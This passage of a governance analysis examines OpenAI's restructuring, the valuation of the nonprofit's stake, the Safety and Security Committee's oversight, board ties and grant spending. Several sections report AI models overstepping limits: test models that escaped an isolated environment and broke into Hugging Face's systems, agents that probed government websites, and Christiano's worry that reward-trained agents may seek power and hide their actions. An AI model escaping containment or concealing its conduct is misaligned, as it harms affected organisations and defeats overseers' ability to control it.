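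Mowshowitz first thought the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, which made the company, and so the nonprofit's loss, look larger. He then added a note correcting the error and apologizing for it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his more modest view that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit over 50% of the shares. At $500 billion, getting 26% instead of 50% is a loss of $120 billion.

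Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft had gained at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI said that Microsoft held 32.5% before the latest funding rounds. He calculated that this should have fallen to 24% once the nonprofit received its shares, but Microsoft ended up with 27%. His calculation assumes that the 32.5% figure excluded the nonprofit's stake. If it already included that stake, new investors alone could explain the fall to 27%.

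The nonprofit's board approved the deal unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers, so "theft" is a strong word for it. The more exact charge is that the directors sold a charity's property for too little. On Levine's figure they probably did, but a much higher total for the caps could reverse that conclusion, and OpenAI has kept the caps secret.

### The case for the deal

The table compares the two sets of terms at the same level of success, but OpenAI argued that the new terms would make it more successful. Before the deal closed, OpenAI said that the recapitalization would let it raise the money it needed and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the PBC. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued more bluntly that if OpenAI could not become a normal company, it would be worth less than the nonprofit's 26% stake anyway.

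By Levine's figure, if OpenAI would have paid out $500 billion with the caps, it would need to pay out about $877 billion without them for the nonprofit to break even. If it would have paid out $1 trillion, it would need to pay out $2.8 trillion. The argument is therefore plausible for moderate success, but much weaker for the enormous success that the caps were designed for.

OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Not For Private Gain reported that the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened with the caps in place.

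Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might refuse a cap, but he saw no reason to lift the caps on existing investments. He also dismissed the risk that investors whose money depended on a restructuring would ask for refunds, because those who had bought in at valuations under $200 billion would hardly want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. His reply is convincing about refunds but less so about Microsoft, which could have objected to the conversion and, as he acknowledged, gave up that power and others in the deal. OpenAI may have had to offer Microsoft something in return, though that does not explain why the nonprofit should have paid for it.

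The new stake is also safer and available sooner. In the table's first row, the nonprofit gets $52 billion instead of nothing, and executives told the OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's own event series, that the nonprofit could start using its resources immediately. The timing matters for the mission because money that arrives after OpenAI has built AGI and paid its investors can't affect how AGI is developed.

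The attorneys general accepted the price, but only Delaware's office described an independent check. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, and one of the three aims of her review was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. She did not say in her announcement what Moelis thought the old claim was worth. In the California memorandum, Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts.

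## How the nonprofit has used its powers since

Most of what outsiders know about the nonprofit's supervision of OpenAI comes from the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit and from a review that Not For Private Gain published in September. The trial's testimony is useful here, but its verdict was based on timing and did not settle whether the nonprofit was doing its job.

### Two delayed releases

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified on 12 May that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

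This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control is real. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, when, or why. The committee has had the authority to delay releases since September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring.

The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. A delay that made OpenAI give up a launch it badly wanted would be a harder test.

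### What the SSC knew about the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain called the incident the most significant test yet of the new governance.

OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After another problem in early July, they made a repair and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission when making decisions like these, and the SSC can overrule them.

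Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the SSC played any part in these decisions or knew about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident. If the SSC knew in June and let the tests continue, it misjudged a serious risk. If it did not know, nobody had given it the information it needed to use its power to intervene.

The second explanation seems more likely, because these were day-to-day research decisions and the SSC consists of part-time directors. In 2024 OpenAI said it would brief them on safety evaluations for major releases, but this incident happened before any release. A veto over releases does little to prevent a model from doing damage during testing. However, the committee's official role covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so it could have asked for earlier warnings.

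The California attorney general's office has announced an investigation of the incident, according to the website *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI's first year under the California memorandum. The investigation may produce a clearer answer. In October, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

### Who decided to pause training

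OpenAI slowed its work after the incident. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the pause in detail, including which teams can stop suspicious activity, but doesn't mention the SSC or the nonprofit.

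Another reason for slowing down was that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That month OpenAI also decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

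It is unclear whether the SSC had any part in the September pause or in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have pressed for all of these decisions in private. But OpenAI had good reason to mention the SSC in August, when critics were asking who supervised the company, and it didn't. This is weak evidence that managers made the August decision themselves. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept delays for safety, but they are little evidence of whether the nonprofit can force it to.

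That distinction could matter because the promise to pause is voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking that policy, but Not For Private Gain found that the policy leaves out the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and mostly covers models released to the public. If OpenAI abandoned the commitment, the SSC might be the only body able to make it stop development.

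The coalition also faulted OpenAI for letting the Preparedness Framework go out of date. OpenAI had meant to update it before any model reached the Critical level, so that safeguards would be ready in advance. When it designated Astra as Critical, it had not updated the policy since April 2025 and was working out the safeguards as it went. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). An active SSC could have insisted on the update earlier.

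### Christiano and the other new directors

Six days after that release, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit laboratory. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that he can observe the PBC's board but cannot vote on it.

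In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve their successors, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade did.

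Companies train AI agents to maximize reward. Christiano fears this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing, and he thinks recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical. He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he calls these numbers subjective.

He does not think OpenAI or the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because a leading developer can do a lot by itself, such as strengthening its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

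The appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The timing complaint is a little unfair, since OpenAI had about six weeks left. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, only a slightly smaller share than the seven of eight when the restructuring closed.

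Christiano's seat on the SSC probably matters more. In 2024 the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of them directors. If its membership has otherwise stayed the same, two of its five members now have no seat on the PBC's board and would need only one more vote for a majority. Christiano also specializes in the risks the committee is supposed to judge, and he had publicly said that OpenAI's current course was not safe enough.

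Two directors who joined in July 2026 had the opposite effect. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, sit on both boards, and their companies are OpenAI customers. Their arrival also gave the PBC eight directors who are not employees, enough for the two-thirds rule to make Altman harder to dismiss.

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors before Christiano as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he, Altman and Brockman also hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum. These ties don't show that any director put business before safety. But the PBC's own board decides whether directors with such ties count as independent,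 and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

### A "grantmaking organization"

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time helping the nonprofit supervise the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced were for grants and general operations. By September, it still had no chief executive.

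Despite this finding, the SSC may have help. The PBC must supply the nonprofit with staff under a secret agreement, and the committee may be borrowing PBC employees. But borrowed staff would have to criticize their own employer's decisions, so they would be a poor substitute for people who work only for the nonprofit.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to the concern when he testified at the Musk trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

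Taylor's answer is less damaging in context than the phrase suggests. He was explaining who does research, and nobody expects the nonprofit to run a laboratory. But he also said that ensuring safety was the PBC's job, without mentioning the SSC. Four months later, the announcement of Christiano's appointment more accurately said that the SSC governs safety and security across all of OpenAI.

Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission. *OpenAI Report Card* repeats this accusation, while Not For Private Gain found that the mission had not changed since the restructuring. The two claims appear to be about different texts. The formal mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, did not include "safely" before the restructuring either. The word seems to come from a looser summary in the nonprofit's older tax returns. Dropping it may be a bad sign about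 priorities, but it did not change the directors' duties, and the PBC's certificate now has an explicit rule on safety decisions.

OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the annual public report on its mission that the California memorandum requires. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI had apparently not published it by early December. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face incident, when the committee had delayed models, and what staff the committee has. Without such details, nobody can judge the committee by the standard Christiano proposed.

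### Where the money has gone

The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A year earlier it had about $14 million.

The total consists of $140.2 billion in PBC stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not previously disclosed. If 26% of the PBC was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $539 billion. The stock and rights together came to about 31% of that, well short of the more than 50% that Mowshowitz considered fair.

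The nonprofit started spending slowly. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In all of 2025, the nonprofit granted about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. Nearly all of that was a single round of grants to 208 US nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes.

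The nonprofit's giving has since sped up. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that by early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Its commitments were therefore ahead of its target.

At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfill. Not For Private Gain pointed out that a private foundation would normally have to spend 5% of its assets each year, or over $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The UCLA legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule does not bind the nonprofit because it still qualifies as a public charity. The nonprofit's assets are also mostly shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded, which are harder to turn into cash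 than an ordinary endowment.

These are reasonable excuses for a slow first year, but OpenAI's forecasts make a slow second or third year hard to defend. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is even roughly right, money the nonprofit spends in the 2040s will come too late to affect how companies develop AGI.

The 2025 grants mostly fail Mowshowitz's third condition, that the money serve the original mission. They may have done good, but training young people and supporting veterans have little to do with whether AGI goes well.

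The nonprofit's plans for 2026 come closer to the original mission. It intends to fund life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. AI resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, fits the mission best. It includes protection against biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). Not For Private Gain considers all four areas consistent with the mission. That is true if "benefits all of humanity" includes using AI to cure diseases, but Mowshowitz wanted the money to help make AGI safe. On his stricter reading, whether the spending fits the mission depends mostly on how much goes to AI resilience.

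One partnership also gives reason to worry that the nonprofit's money will pay for OpenAI's marketing. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships from company funds. If the PBC would otherwise have paid for OpenAI's partnership, the nonprofit in effect gave the money to OpenAI's shareholders.

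A much larger transfer is possible. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not ruled out taking its contribution from the nonprofit's stock. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the nonprofit would then lose about $43 billion, roughly a thousand times what it gave away in 2025, while OpenAI's other shareholders would lose nothing.

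### What a stock market listing could change

AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork to sell its shares to the public. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the SSC's approval rights would survive.

The Class N rights should survive unless the nonprofit gives them up, and it would have to notify California's attorney general first. The main danger is that directors who sit on both boards could give something up to make the shares easier to sell. The SSC's rights are harder to assess because they depend on an unpublished contract. OpenAI's prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares, may settle both questions, since companies normally have to tell investors who controls them.

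New shares would also dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake. Not For Private Gain calculates that it may already have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. At that level, if every share has one vote, shareholders would still need about 86% of the stock the nonprofit does not own to remove a PBC director against its wishes, down from 90% at closing.

A bigger change would come from Delaware's lower threshold for lawsuits against listed companies. At the March valuation, shareholders must together hold about $17 billion of stock to sue over the balancing duty. Once OpenAI is listed, $2 million of stock will be enough. Shareholders could then sue far more easily, whether they think OpenAI gives up too much revenue for the mission or too little.
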